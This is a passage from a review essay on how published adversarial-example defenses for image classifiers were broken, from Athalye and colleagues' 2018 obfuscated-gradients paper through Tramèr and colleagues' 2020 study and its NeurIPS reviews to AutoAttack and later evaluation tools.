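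Athalye and colleagues used the same averaging on a defense that randomises the network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, drew on the game-theory idea that the best strategy against an opponent is often a random one. Their method, SAP, switches off some units in each layer at random and is more likely to keep those that respond strongly. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps and reported an accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10, a result that later needed correction.

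### Defenses that run a long computation first

Two defenses try to replace a suspicious image with a similar but more natural one before classifying it. They search for the replacement in a loop, and an attacker who differentiates through the loop is in effect differentiating through an extremely deep network. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor per layer. A hundred factors of 0.5 shrink it to about 10^−30 of its original size, and a hundred factors of 2 enlarge it by about 10^30. Athalye and colleagues call these vanishing and exploding gradients.

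Their technique for this type is reparameterization, which they tried on Defense-GAN. This defense uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers z into an image of a handwritten digit. Given an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, and classifies G(z) instead of x. The attacker can avoid differentiating through that search by looking for adversarial images only among those that G can produce:

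$$\text{minimize}_z\;\;\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z)),$$

where ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. The gradient now passes through the generator only once. On MNIST, this always found an adversarial image, and the average change was 1.46 times what an undefended classifier required.

But the attack works only on an idealised Defense-GAN that always finds the closest image. The real one finds an approximate match, and that small error made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then applied BPDA to the real defense and reduced its accuracy to 55%, the only partial break among the seven. They had already used BPDA on PixelDefend, the other defense of this type, whose designers thought an attack on the complete system impractical because of the vanishing gradients and the amount of computation they required. Reparameterization therefore broke none of the nine defenses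 as their designers had built them.

### Reported and measured accuracy

| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy in the defense paper | Accuracy measured by Athalye and colleagues | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 79.16% | 20% | BPDA |
| Image transformations (strongest) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0.5% | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% | EOT |
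| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% to over 95%, depending on the network | 55% | BPDA |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% | no break |

The rows can't be used to rank the defenses because they use different datasets and limits. Defense-GAN's 55% looks high partly because MNIST is much easier than the other two datasets, and the figure is only an upper bound. The comparison understates how badly the image transformations were broken, because the attackers used smaller changes than the defense paper had allowed.

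The last row suggests a problem for reviewers. On CIFAR-10, a reviewer relying only on the submitted papers would have seen robust accuracy of 79% for one defense and 16% for another. The 79% looked better still because it was for larger changes to the images, but the 16% came from a stronger attack. If conferences favour high robust accuracy without asking how hard authors tried to lower it, authors have a reason to use weak attacks. ICLR accepted both papers, so this case does not show that its reviewers made that mistake.

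### Warning signs and advice

The paper also lists five signs that a defense may be masking gradients, each based on comparing a stronger attack with a weaker one. The first is that an attack with one large step does better than an attack with many small steps, which probably means the longer search got stuck. The second is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, even though a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. The third is that raising the limit on changes to the image does not raise the success rate. The fourth is that an attack with no limit sometimes fails, even though the attacker could replace the whole image. The fifth is that trying 100,000 random points within the limit finds an adversarial example when gradient descent does not.

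Some of these signs were visible in the defense papers themselves. The Defense-GAN paper reported that a Carlini–Wagner attack with no limit on the size of the change fooled the most vulnerable network only 30% of the time. Ma and colleagues had run a similar attack on their detector, and it never succeeded. Reviewers could have noticed either result without running any code. Madry and colleagues, whose defense held, had run all the relevant checks. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not catch every case of gradient masking.

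About half the paper concerns how to evaluate a defense. Much of this advice was already in print, as its authors say, and the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and others later expanded it. Athalye and colleagues complain that many of the defense papers claimed robustness without stating a limit, which leaves nothing definite to test. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time. If an attack succeeds equally often against two defenses, they consider the defenses equally robust, even if the attack takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other.

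Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack in an evaluation to the test set in ordinary machine learning. Researchers who adjust a model after seeing its test results can no longer trust those results. Similarly, a designer who changes a defense to stop an attack has shown only that the new version stops that attack, and has to design another attack for the new version. In a second set of slides, they say the purpose of an evaluation is to fail to show that the defense is wrong. They estimated that evaluation took up half the space in most of the defense papers, and they did not accuse the ICLR authors of carelessness.

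### How the defense authors responded

At ICML, Athalye and colleagues said they had reproduced the original results against the weaker attacks and had shown their own results to the researchers who developed the defenses. The attack paper's footnotes record a few of the replies. The researchers who proposed the image transformations said they had included three of the five only as baselines. They also suggested that quilting might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it was done. Neither point contradicts the measured accuracy, and the second changes the threat model.

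Ma and colleagues replied that they had proposed LID only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. If a break means showing that a defense fails under its authors' own conditions, the LID result does not count as one. Athalye and colleagues record the objection and answer that readers would naturally wonder whether the detector could serve as a defense. That is a fair reason to test LID, but a weaker reason to include it among the seven. Without it, the paper has five complete breaks and one partial break among eight defenses, which would hardly change its conclusion.

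The researchers who developed SAP found a mistake in the attack paper. In September 2020, SAP's lead author, Guneet Dhillon, and Carlini jointly published *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). Athalye and colleagues had built their own implementation of SAP, and a flaw in it weakened the defense. The 2018 attack was not effective against a correct implementation. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA in a new way and reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

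SAP was therefore breakable, as the 2018 paper had concluded, but for more than two years the published evidence for this was invalid. Reviewers had little chance of noticing, because an adversarial image is easy to check only with the right model, and the mistake was in the model itself. Only four of the nine defense papers had come with complete code, and SAP's was not one of them. Athalye and colleagues had released their code, which presumably made the flaw easier to find. Attack papers therefore need the same scrutiny as defense papers, even when their conclusions turn out to be right.

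The breaks have had less effect on the official record. ICLR's website still lists Dhillon and colleagues' paper, as well as the thermometer paper by Buckman and colleagues with its original claim to increase robustness significantly. A reader would not learn from either abstract that anyone had broken the defense.

### The award and what was new

ICML received nearly 2,500 submissions in 2018 and accepted about 620. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* won one of the two best paper awards, and *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* won the other. There were also three runners-up. The awards page from ICML (2018) lists titles and authors but no reasons, so any account of why the committee chose the paper is a guess. The choice at least shows that a paper devoted to breaking defenses could win the conference's highest honour. It also caused ICML little embarrassment, since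 a different conference had reviewed the broken papers.

A hostile reviewer could have argued that the paper had "limited novelty", as Euro S&P reviewers had said of the distillation attack. The abstract calls obfuscated gradients "a kind of gradient masking", and researchers already knew that gradient masking was not a complete defense. BPDA with the identity function as its approximation amounts to the straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues had described in 2013 for training networks. EOT came from Athalye's earlier work. Ilyas and colleagues had independently developed nearly the same attack on Defense-GAN, and the attack on LID needed no new method.

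Athalye and colleagues defined obfuscated gradients more narrowly than gradient masking. In earlier cases of gradient masking, a network had learned during training to give misleading gradients, whereas obfuscated gradients result from how someone designed the defense, so an attacker can find the cause by reading the defense paper. On a slide headed "Isn't this just gradient masking?", Athalye and colleagues instead argued that if it were, seven of the nine ICLR defenses would not have relied on it. That reliance shows that the existing explanation had not reached the people designing defenses or the reviewers who accepted their papers. It does not show that the idea was new, because researchers can keep making a mistake that others have already explained.

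The stronger case for the paper is that its methods worked on defenses it did not cover. Later in 2018, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini used only existing techniques to reduce the two white-box defenses at that year's CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, to 0% accuracy. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the three types of obfuscated gradients as a formal definition, from which students can learn to recognise a flawed defense without knowing about the ones at ICLR 2018.

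The CVPR note gives a rough idea of how the ICML paper would have looked as a plain list of breaks. Its result is as decisive as any in the longer paper, since the accuracy of both defenses fell to zero, but it is short, has no new technique, and was presented at a workshop. The ICML paper covered more defenses, gave a common explanation for their failure, and provided tools that other researchers could reuse. Reviewers could value it for its technique, BPDA, or for its seven-of-nine finding. The award is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a paper that offered only the breaks.

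In their ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues asked for more papers that re-evaluate published defenses, arguing that no single paper can include a thorough enough test of its own defense. Carlini and a different group of co-authors wrote such a paper in 2020, covering thirteen more defenses. By then, its reviewers could regard the main techniques as well known.

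## Thirteen broken defenses at NeurIPS 2020: what the reviewers wrote

By 2020 most researchers were following the advice to test defenses against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Florian Tramèr, then at Stanford, wrote the paper with Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry, whose own adversarial training had survived the 2018 study. To find out whether the better-tested defenses were any more robust, they chose thirteen and broke every one. They submitted the results to NeurIPS, where a reviewer objected that the techniques were old.

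### How they chose the defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose only defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, because acceptance meant that independent reviewers had found them interesting and sound. Each defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. Some of the chosen defenses still turned out to share a weakness. The thirteen are not a random sample, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for published defenses in general. But Tramèr and colleagues reported every defense they picked, which rules out the suspicion that they tried many and wrote up only the ones they broke.

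At least two of the thirteen defenses had appeared at NeurIPS, so its reviewers, unlike ICML's in 2018, were assessing evidence against papers their own conference had accepted.

Tramèr and colleagues' summaries show that three of the thirteen defense papers contain no explicit adaptive evaluation: one on a sparse Fourier transform, one on error-correcting codes, and one on EMPIR, a group of networks that compute at different levels of numerical precision. A fourth used only standard attacks, though Tramèr and colleagues thought its design called for nothing more. The abstract is therefore not quite right to describe all thirteen as broken despite attempts at adaptive evaluation, and "nearly all", the phrase they use elsewhere, is also a little too strong.

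### k-winners-take-all

Most networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to the output of each unit. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) instead kept the k largest values in a layer and set all the others to zero. In their most robust networks, k was a tenth of the number of values in the layer.

Suppose a layer has four units with outputs 0.90, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.10, and k is 2. The first two units pass on their values and the other two pass on zero. If an attacker changes one pixel very slightly and the third output rises to 0.53, the third unit replaces the second. If the next layer multiplies the second unit's value by 3 and the third unit's by −3, their joint contribution jumps from 1.56 to −1.59, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. Xiao and colleagues proved that, for a layer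 with random weights, the wider the layer is, the smaller the change to the image needed to alter which units pass on their values. The network can still learn, because adjusting the weights causes such jumps much less often than adjusting the image does.

Xiao and colleagues went through the defenses that the 2018 paper had broken and argued that theirs was different because it left the gradient undefined instead of hiding it. They knew of no smooth approximation that BPDA could use. They wrote that even if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer and defeat any attack that relied on estimated gradients.

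Xiao and colleagues' experimental results seemed to support the defense. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031, an ordinary adversarially trained network kept 43.6% accuracy under the strongest of five attacks, while the same network with k-winners-take-all kept 50.7%. They also checked for one of the warning signs from the 2018 list, black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones, and did not find it.

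Tramèr and colleagues made no attempt to approximate the defense layer by layer. They estimated the average slope of the loss in a small region around the image. In its simplest form, such an estimate is

$$g(x)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i,$$

where L is the loss, each u_i is a random direction and σ is a small distance. Each term measures how much the loss rises in one direction and weights that direction by the rise. One jump hardly affects an average over thousands of directions. The idea is close to expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method for randomised defenses, although this defense has no randomness in it. With 20,000 small changes for each estimate and 100 steps of PGD, the attack needs about two million runs of the network per image. It reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

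Adding k-winners-take-all therefore made an adversarially trained network much less robust, as adding thermometer encoding had in 2018. In both cases, this happened because the attack used in training was too weak.

### A detector that looks for unusual reactions to noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, an ICML paper, proposed to detect adversarial images by adding random noise to them. They argued that an attacker's change is fitted so closely to one image that noise partly undoes it. Write f_y(x) for the logit of class y. If the network assigns the image x to class y, the detector computes, for every other class z,

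$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta)=\big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big],$$

where η is the noise. Suppose an attacker has made the network label a cat as a dog, with logits of 10 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". If noise changes these to 8 and 6, the difference between "cat" and "dog" goes from −6 to −2, a rise of 4. For an unaltered photograph of a dog, it might rise by 0.3. The detector averages the rise over many draws of noise, standardises it for each pair of classes, and rejects the image if any result exceeds a threshold.

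On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD images and rejected only 0.2% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defense. They used the attack that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017 on the most resistant of the ten detectors they tested, and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, and the detector rejected 4.5% of clean images. They state in their introduction that an adversary who knows about the defense cannot evade the detector, although more than a quarter of the attack images went undetected in this test.

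This is a good example of reusing an adaptive attack from an earlier break without redesigning it for the new defense, which Tramèr and colleagues call a common mistake. The borrowed attack searches for an image that keeps its wrong label under noise, but to pass this detector, an image has to react to noise the way a clean image does. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the usual attacks don't produce such images, because Carlini–Wagner images are more sensitive to noise than clean ones and PGD images are less sensitive.

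Their own attack takes a clean image x* from another class and alters x until the two sets of logits match:

$$\text{minimize}_{x'}\;\;\|z(x')-z(x^*)\|_2^2,$$

where z(x) is the list of logits for x. If the match is good, the network gives the altered cat the scores of a real dog, and the detector finds nothing odd about them. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise as well reduced it to 0%. The method, known as feature adversaries, dates from 2016. Nor was the finding entirely new, because Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had published a way to bypass the same detector the previous July.

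### How completely the others fell

| Defense (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What the new attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | larger steps, more of them, repeated runs, then a newer attack |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | removed operations that spoil the gradient, and aimed at each wrong class in turn |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with detectors | 30% | 11% | fooled only the detector for the chosen class |
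| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | averaged the gradient over the defense's random choices |

The limits on the attacker differ between rows, so the defenses cannot be compared with one another. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that the original tests were too weak, not to reach 0% accuracy in every case. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy, but the same network without it kept 42.5%, so the defense added very little. ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, seems to have had some real effect. It kept 15% accuracy, and the attack did no better when the attackers removed the reconstruction step.

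Reviewers had accepted two papers with claims that should have looked suspicious from reading alone. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, after which a classifier with ten classes can only guess. The paper on a speech recognition defense reported that an unlimited attack sometimes failed to fool its detector. The failure of an unlimited attack was already on the 2018 list of warning signs.

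Before submitting, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defenses and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams replied and confirmed that the results were accurate, and the thirteenth did not answer. All thirteen had published their code or supplied it on request, so a mistake like the faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning was much less likely. The teams that replied may still have disagreed about what the results meant, but no reviewer questioned the breaks themselves.

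### The three reviews

NeurIPS (2020) published three reviews of the paper, each with a comment added after the rebuttal. The reviews don't include scores, so readers cannot tell how far apart the reviewers were at the start.

Reviewer 1 saw the paper's main contribution as guidance on testing defenses, but doubted that people would follow it. The reviewer thought that researchers proposing new defenses might neglect strong adaptive attacks, deliberately or not, and that the arms race would continue. The reviewer therefore asked whether the failures could be turned into a few automated attacks, and mentioned AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein had published at ICML that year. The reviewer also asked about using query-based black-box attacks against all thirteen defenses, wanted tests of more defenses that use adversarial training, and complained that the explanations of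 how the attacks worked were mostly in the supplement.

Reviewer 1 accepted the result but objected as a potential user, wanting a tool that somebody could run. Such a tool would also have helped reviewers of defense papers, who have no time to design an attack for each submission.

Reviewer 2, who claimed a long publication record in security, was the most enthusiastic about the paper's purpose. This reviewer wrote that the paper was important because it "shows the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted". On this view, the finding is about peer review as much as about the defenses, and breaking thirteen defenses from leading conferences is more significant than breaking one. The reviewer did not discuss whether the attacks used new techniques.

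Reviewer 2 complained that the paper did not say precisely what each attacker could do, including whether the attacker gets gradients, scores for every class or only the final label, and whether the attacker holds some or all of the training data. The reviewer warned that security researchers use "white-box" in a completely different sense, and that an attacker who sees only labels can in some ways be more powerful. The reviewer cited *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), which assumes an attacker who has the entire training set and can query the model. *Beware the Black-Box* describes Xiao and colleagues' black-box test of k-winners-take-all as weak because it was not adaptive.

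The complaint is fair, since readers can check that a break respects the defense's conditions only if the paper states them. It would have been more serious if the thirteen defenses had assumed different attackers. Tramèr and colleagues apologized and explained that all thirteen assumed an attacker with full access to the parameters, and that every attack kept to the limits in the original paper. A few of the attacks used black-box methods, but only to get around masked gradients. Reviewer 2 wrote after the rebuttal that simply saying "white-box" was not enough.

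Reviewer 3 praised the paper but questioned its novelty. The reviewer called the paper very well written, the problem a burning issue and the experiments reproducible, and credited Tramèr and colleagues with checking their results with the defense authors. The first objection was that the problem was not new, because earlier papers had already shown that defenses fail against stronger attacks than the ones in their own tests. The second was that Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses with existing methods, such as EOT, BPDA and better settings for PGD, so "the technical part is not novel". Carlini, one of the paper's authors, is also an author of three of the four papers that the reviewer cited in support.

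Reviewer 3 also asked how many of the thirteen defenses had needed a hand-built attack, since better settings for PGD seemed to be enough for many of them. The reviewer suggested dropping some and giving the space to those that involved a new idea. That would have made the paper more readable but weaker, because readers cannot tell whether the other attacks succeeded if they see only the most interesting breaks.

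### The rebuttal and the decision

Most of the rebuttal was about AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that it left k-winners-take-all with 19% accuracy, while their own attack reduced it to almost zero. They also noted that AutoAttack works only on standard classifiers, whereas five of the thirteen defenses try to detect adversarial inputs. The hard part of attacking a detector is finding a suitable loss function, and they did not see how AutoAttack could do that. They added that anyone could design a worthless defense that AutoAttack fails to break, by taking one that already resists query-based attacks, such as a randomised defense, and adding a rounding step to mask the gradients.

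The last argument reappears in the published paper by Tramèr and colleagues as an informal rule that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. If so, no fixed attack works against every defense. But a program might design a different attack for each defense, so the rule does not establish the abstract's claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Within months, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, presented a program that searches through combinations of known attack components. They tested it on 23 defenses and reported better results than AutoAttack's.

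Reviewer 3's question about how many defenses needed a hand-built attack has no exact answer, but the suspicion behind it was partly right. Ensemble diversity lost most of its accuracy to ordinary PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, taking 250 steps instead of 10 then reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack reduced it to 7%. The attack that removed the remaining 7% did not exist when the defense paper came out. The AutoAttack paper had tested four of the same thirteen defenses, and the published version of "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" claims a clear advantage on only two of them. Detectors, however, clearly do need a specially designed attack, as the borrowed attack on Roth and colleagues' defense shows.

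Tramèr and colleagues did not dispute that they had used existing techniques. They replied that this was a strength of the paper, because it showed that defense authors had the tools to test their own work but used them badly.

Reviewer 1 wrote that the rebuttal had dealt with most of the concerns, and asked for more detailed advice on each type of attack. Reviewer 3 wrote that the authors had answered the concerns about related work and should include the discussion in the paper. Neither reviewer said in these comments whether they had changed their mind about technical novelty.

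The published version shows some effect of the reviews. The conclusion now has a passage on AutoAttack, which Reviewer 3 had listed as missing from the submission. The passage looks like a late addition, since its reference prints as a question mark. The background section states that all the defenses claim white-box robustness and says in a sentence what the attacker knows, but it lacks the separate description of each attacker that Reviewer 2 wanted. All thirteen defenses stayed in. Each gets about a paragraph in the main text and a full account in the appendix.

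In the one-paragraph meta-review that NeurIPS published, the area chair described the original reviews as mixed and mentioned concerns about how the authors had chosen the defenses and analysed their findings. After "several rounds of discussions" and a good rebuttal, the area chair wrote, the reviewers tended to agree that the paper "has its value although being not perfect", and the area chair recommended acceptance. The area chair did not list novelty among the concerns or say which argument changed anyone's mind, so the acceptance is not evidence that the reply about existing techniques persuaded Reviewer 3.

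### Is a break by known methods a small contribution?

Reviewer 3's second objection can be set out as an argument:

1. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses with techniques that already existed.
2. A paper makes a large contribution only if it introduces new techniques.
3. Therefore their contribution is small.

The reviewer never states the second premise, but without it the first is only a description of the paper.

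The first premise is true, even for one of the "new tricks" that Reviewer 3 praised. The reviewer gave multi-targeted attacks as an example, but Tramèr and colleagues credit that method to a 2019 paper by other researchers. For most of the defenses, however, the attack as a whole was new. To break the odds-are-odd detector, for example, somebody had to notice that it checks whether an image reacts normally to noise, and then see that copying the logits of a clean image would pass that check. A mathematical proof can likewise be new even if it uses known lemmas. The comparison is weaker for several of the thirteen cases, where the new part was a larger step size or an average over random choices, which experienced attackers would have tried first.

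The second premise is the weak one because it confuses a new technique with a new finding. The finding here depended on using no new technique. If Tramèr and colleagues had needed to invent an attack to break k-winners-take-all, Xiao and colleagues could have said that nobody could have run the test in 2019. Because the attack used familiar parts, it showed that the original evaluation was inadequate by the standards of its own time. A reviewer who marks the paper down for using old methods is marking it down for the evidence for its main claim. Tramèr and colleagues' reply therefore succeeds against the second objection.

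It is a weaker answer to the first objection, that the problem was not new. Carlini and various co-authors had been breaking published defenses since 2016, so anyone who had followed this work would have expected the next thirteen to be broken too. Tramèr and colleagues answered that earlier defense authors had lacked the motivation and the tools to run strong adaptive tests, while nearly all of these thirteen claimed to follow the best current practice. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, since by their own estimate a third of defenses already had adaptive evaluations in 2018, and three of the thirteen had none in 2020. The new finding, that adaptive evaluation as researchers practiced it did not prevent false claims, therefore rests on about ten defenses.

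The failure of these defenses probably did not surprise specialists in attacks. But it meant that reviewers of defense papers who had learned to look for a section headed "adaptive attacks", and to trust what was in it, could no longer rely on that shortcut. Reviewer 2 seems to have read the paper in roughly this way, which is the best case for its significance. Reviewers 2 and 3 largely agreed on the facts, since both accepted that the thirteen defenses failed and that others had failed before them. Reviewer 3 found the new failures less interesting because of the earlier ones, while Reviewer 2 took them as a sign that conferences were still accepting poor work.

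### Why the paper presents itself as a guide

The 2020 paper puts method first, whereas the 2018 paper announced its finding in its title and gave readers named techniques. In the abstract, Tramèr and colleagues contrast their work with earlier evaluations that "focused mainly on the end result", and at one point they call the paper a tutorial. For each defense, they explain how it works and why they chose it, list their first guesses about its weaknesses, report the experiments that followed, and end with the lessons. They sort the attacks into six themes, such as attacking only the parts of a defense that matter or checking that a higher loss means a better attack, under a general rule to keep attacks simple. They also say they do not wish to claim that the ideas behind the defenses have no merit.

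This framing may be a response to what reviewers expect. A paper with no new technique, and with a result that many readers could have guessed, has to offer something else, and a general method is the obvious candidate. The reviews fit this interpretation. Reviewer 1 named the guidance as a main contribution, Reviewer 2 praised the "way of reasoning", and Reviewer 3 found the techniques old but thought the classification of attacks was new.

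This is my inference from the text and the reviews, and the authors give a different reason. They suspected that people designing defenses kept copying old adaptive attacks partly because earlier papers had shown only the final attack, without the reasoning or failed attempts behind it. If so, another list of breaks would have encouraged more copying. Both explanations could be true, and the authors' reason would justify the format even if no reviewer had asked for novelty.

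The framing also drew attention to the guide's general lesson, which had weaker evidence than the breaks. Reviewers 1 and 3 directed many of their questions at the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and the authors spent much of their rebuttal defending it. The evidence for the breaks was very strong, with shared code and confirmation from twelve of the thirteen teams.

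## Attacks published as general tools: AutoAttack and its successors

One of the NeurIPS reviewers in 2020 wanted a fixed set of attacks that anybody could run. ICML published the best-known such set that year. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which uses the same settings on every defense. Croce and Hein had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines got wrong results, and they blamed the need to tune attacks for each defense.

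### How AutoAttack works

PGD requires the user to choose a step size and a loss function, and a poor choice of either can make a weak defense look strong. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, and the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of twice the limit ε to explore the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising. It then restarts from the best image found.

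The usual loss, cross-entropy, has the weakness that made defensive distillation look strong: when the logits are very large, its gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein replaced it with a ratio,

$$\text{loss}=\frac{b-a}{m_1-m_3},$$

where a is the logit of the correct class, b is the highest logit of any other class, and m_1 and m_3 are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If a network gives the correct class a logit of 5 and two other classes 3 and 1, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a network can't hide its gradients just by enlarging its logits. The loss turns positive when another class overtakes the correct one.

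AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD first with cross-entropy and then with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. It also runs two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Square Attack, a black-box method, tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts against the defense if any of the four attacks flips its label. The variety matters because on one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD left 89% accuracy with cross-entropy but 0% with the new loss.

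Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For the 49 models without randomness, it found lower accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, including eight for which it fell by more than 30. For another 35, the drop was smaller and corrected the reported figure without destroying the defense. In nine tests of randomized defenses, accuracy was always lower than reported, and in seven of them it was lower by more than 10 points.

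The paper therefore gave reviewers a new algorithm and a new loss to judge, even if they found the broken defenses unsurprising. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack, and the leaderboard RobustBench adopted it. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which used a program to assemble similar sets of attacks, the leaderboard covered more than 120 models and listed the best known accuracy for each beside the AutoAttack result.

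### Where AutoAttack falls short

AutoAttack reduced a k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.5%, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to almost zero. The reason may be gradient masking, since a standard warning sign is a black-box attack that beats white-box ones. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20% accuracy, while the two runs of Auto-PGD left 32% and 40%, and FAB failed entirely. Someone who had read the defense paper would know to average the loss over a small region, but AutoAttack runs the same steps against every defense.

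It also doesn't suit many detectors, because it searches only for an image that the model mislabels and doesn't check whether a detector would reject that image. RobustBench avoids some of the other hard cases by excluding defenses that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (ICML 2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined defenses that run an optimisation while classifying. Such a defense adjusts either the image or the network for each input, usually to remove an attacker's changes. The researchers tested nine defenses, six of which had appeared at major conferences, and found that all nine papers had overstated their defenses' robustness. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

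| Defense | Reported accuracy | Measured accuracy | Same network without the defense | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification with a score-based generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times longer |
| Online purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times longer |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times longer |
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times longer |
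| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times longer |

The fourth column is the most useful, because many of these defenses are added to a network that adversarial training has already made robust. Croce and colleagues conclude that four of the nine weakened the underlying network. For three of the four, the loss was only one or two points, so it is safer to say that those three added nothing. The anti-adversary defense raises the network's confidence in whatever label it already predicts. This almost never changes the label, so an attack that uses only labels did equally well with and without the defense.

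Some of the defense authors had got misleading results from AutoAttack. They had made adversarial images using the underlying network and then tested the full defense on them, which is called a transfer attack. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, so most of the images they transferred from a robust network were unaltered. The neural ODE defense kept 60.9% accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images, but only 52.2% on images from Auto-PGD, which was set to return altered images even when it failed. Another of the defense papers had reported 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.83% under the much older Carlini–Wagner attack. This should have puzzled its reviewers, since AutoAttack was supposed to be the harder test.

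Croce and colleagues say that the main elements of their attacks came from earlier work, and that the hard part was finding the right combination for each defense. A NeurIPS reviewer had objected to the same thing in 2020. ICML accepted their paper, which also classified the defenses and gave a checklist for testing them, but the acceptance doesn't show which part the reviewers valued.

### Finding out why an attack failed

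A table of failed attacks would be more informative if readers could tell whether the attacks had run properly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021; published at NeurIPS 2022) defines six signs that an attack has gone wrong, which a program can check automatically.

| Sign that the attack went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) |
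| The loss varies by 10% or more within a tiny distance of the image | Average over many nearby points |
| The search passed through an adversarial image but returned a different one | Return the best image found |
| The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model | Attack the whole defense |
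| An attack with no limit on the changes fails | Choose a different loss |

The third sign exposed a bug in the four most widely used attack libraries. Their PGD code returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model, so some published evaluations had discarded successful attacks.

Pintor and colleagues tried their method on seven defenses, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weak. On 100 test images, they reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 67% to 9%, while two versions of Auto-PGD reduced it only to 35% and 28%. Two of the six signs were still present at 9%, correctly indicating that a better attack existed. The method also flagged six newer defenses, five of them from RobustBench, because attacks with no limit on perturbation size sometimes failed on them. Pintor and colleagues called those evaluations unreliable but did not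 produce stronger attacks, so their results justify retesting the six defenses but do not show that they are weak.

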